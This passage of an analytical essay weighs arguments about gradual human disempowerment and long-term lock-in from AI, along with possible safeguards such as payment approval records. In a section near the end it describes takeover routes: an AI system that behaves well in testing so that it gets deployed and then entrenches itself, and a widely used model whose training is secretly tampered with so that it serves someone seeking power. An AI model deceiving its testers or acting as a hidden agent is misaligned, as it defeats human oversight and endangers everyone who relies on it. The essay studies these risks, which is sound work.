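He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, that some countries may still end up disempowered, and that AI systems might try to take over whatever the public thinks. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but expect a state with AI police and surveillance to stop it early.

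Several of the histories support Jedlička. As local governments dropped Flock's plate cameras, the network became less useful to those that stayed, which gave them more reason to leave. New York's subway union has kept its conductors. New Jersey and Oregon once had similar bans on self-service petrol but now have different rules.

Other cases fit the gradual scenario better, such as Claude Code's quick change of default, the EU's postponed oversight duty and Meta's return to face recognition.

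Resistance tended to succeed where people could see what they objected to and had little to lose to a rival. A town without plate cameras doesn't lose its residents to the next town, and New York's subway has no competing subway, so neither faced the pressure from rivals that the two suppliers did. Resistance is harder when the change is a software setting and a rival profits when someone refuses it.

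The successes also depended on leverage, which the union had through its contract and residents had through their votes. Kulveit and colleagues predict that such leverage will shrink as AI replaces people, so resistance that works in 2026 doesn't refute their prediction. The disagreement is over whether people will organise while they still have something to withhold. Jedlička gives a good reason to think they might, since people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened.

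A country that keeps people in charge preserves their skills and gives others a working example to copy, but it may also be at a disadvantage against countries that hand over more control. Countries will most likely hand over control to different degrees rather than all moving together. Competition would then push the more cautious ones towards the others, most strongly in trade and defence.

### Lock-in over centuries

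Economists use "lock-in" to mean that no party finds it worthwhile to switch alone. Writers on the long-term future use it to mean something much larger. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at some point in time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards.

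Suppose that ten sets of values each have a 10% chance of guiding the world's most powerful governments a thousand years from now. If a war ends and one set then has a 95% chance, the world's values have become locked in by this definition, even though no one yet knows what laws those governments will pass. Human extinction would also count as lock-in.

Their main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Such an institution would have to solve three problems:

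1. **Preserving its goals.** It could store them digitally in many places and follow the majority of the copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most are corrupt is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.
2. **Staying faithful to them.** AI systems might change as they learn. The institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system and ask it to judge difficult cases.
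3. **Surviving its enemies.** A coalition with unchallenged economic and military power could stop rivals from arming, and it would not rely on human soldiers or officials who might rebel.

The claim is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. It also assumes that developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the intended goals, a problem that was unsolved when the claim was made.

The philosopher William MacAskill finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he is more worried about rulers who could change course but never choose to. He argues that such rulers wouldn't need permanent control at the start. In what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more.

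A protocol can last a long time without control passing to autonomous systems. Germany's railways kept the same track width under the Kaiser and under Hitler. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol could still carry agents' requests in fifty years, whether those requests came from a refund clerk or a dictator. How long a connection lasts is weak evidence of who gives the orders, or whether the same people will give them later.

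Handoffs affect the distribution of power when they replace people who used to limit that power by refusing to cooperate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that rulers have often fallen because the army or the security forces turned on them or stood aside. Whoever controls an army that needs no soldiers no longer faces that danger. A million autonomous refund desks would matter less to humanity's long-term control than one such army, so counting handoffs across the economy is a poor way to measure the risk.

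Davidson argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income from them goes to people, so a few people gain extreme power rather than everyone becoming powerless. But ownership may not be enough to keep control. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. The difference would matter little to most people, who would lose their influence either way.

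### When the equipment matters less, and when it matters more

Very fast progress would make the installed base less important, because by the timing formula unprepared firms would soon follow the prepared ones. MacAskill thinks AI could compress many decades of new technology into a few years. After that, it would hardly matter which firms had bought connections in 2026, though it could still matter which rules and governments were in place when the period began. If AI spreads more slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the installed base matters more, but people also have more time to respond.

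The second reason is that people could lose control without any organisation choosing to hand it over. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of possible routes to long-term lock-in, describes two cases. In one, an AI system behaves well during testing so that it will be deployed, then entrenches itself. In the other, somebody tampers with the training of a widely used model so that it secretly serves them, and uses it to seize power once it runs important infrastructure. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control while AI does what its owners want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what its owners want.

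If he is right, much of the concern about approval gates is misplaced. But the systems already installed would still affect how much damage a secretly disloyal model could do. One that only drafts replies for a clerk can mislead her, while one with a payment connection can move the money itself. The phone carriers' wiretap systems posed a similar danger once intruders were inside the network.

The same equipment can also carry safeguards, so it matters more how organisations build it. Kulveit and colleagues want to track what share of major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. If agents paid through standard connections that recorded whether anyone had approved each payment, banks could count the unapproved ones.

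Banks could also act on the count. If the main card networks charged more for unapproved payments, they would change both suppliers' payoffs on the same day, which the suppliers needed but could not arrange alone. The networks could use agent identities to tell whom to charge, and rollbacks to reverse payments made in error.

Safeguards for individuals would probably not be enough. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* considers a world in which everyone has a personal AI that faithfully serves them, and concludes that this would help only slightly, partly because states and companies pursue goals of their own. They would presumably have AI systems too, and far more money to spend on them.

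Central safeguards have the opposite weakness. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another can shift the burden onto the corrector, as when people who lose their jobs to AI come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Central control over agents' payments would create the same kind of dependence. A government that could halt every agent's payments within hours could stop a faulty purchasing system before it emptied its owners' accounts, but it could just as easily cut off an opposition party that used agents to pay its staff.
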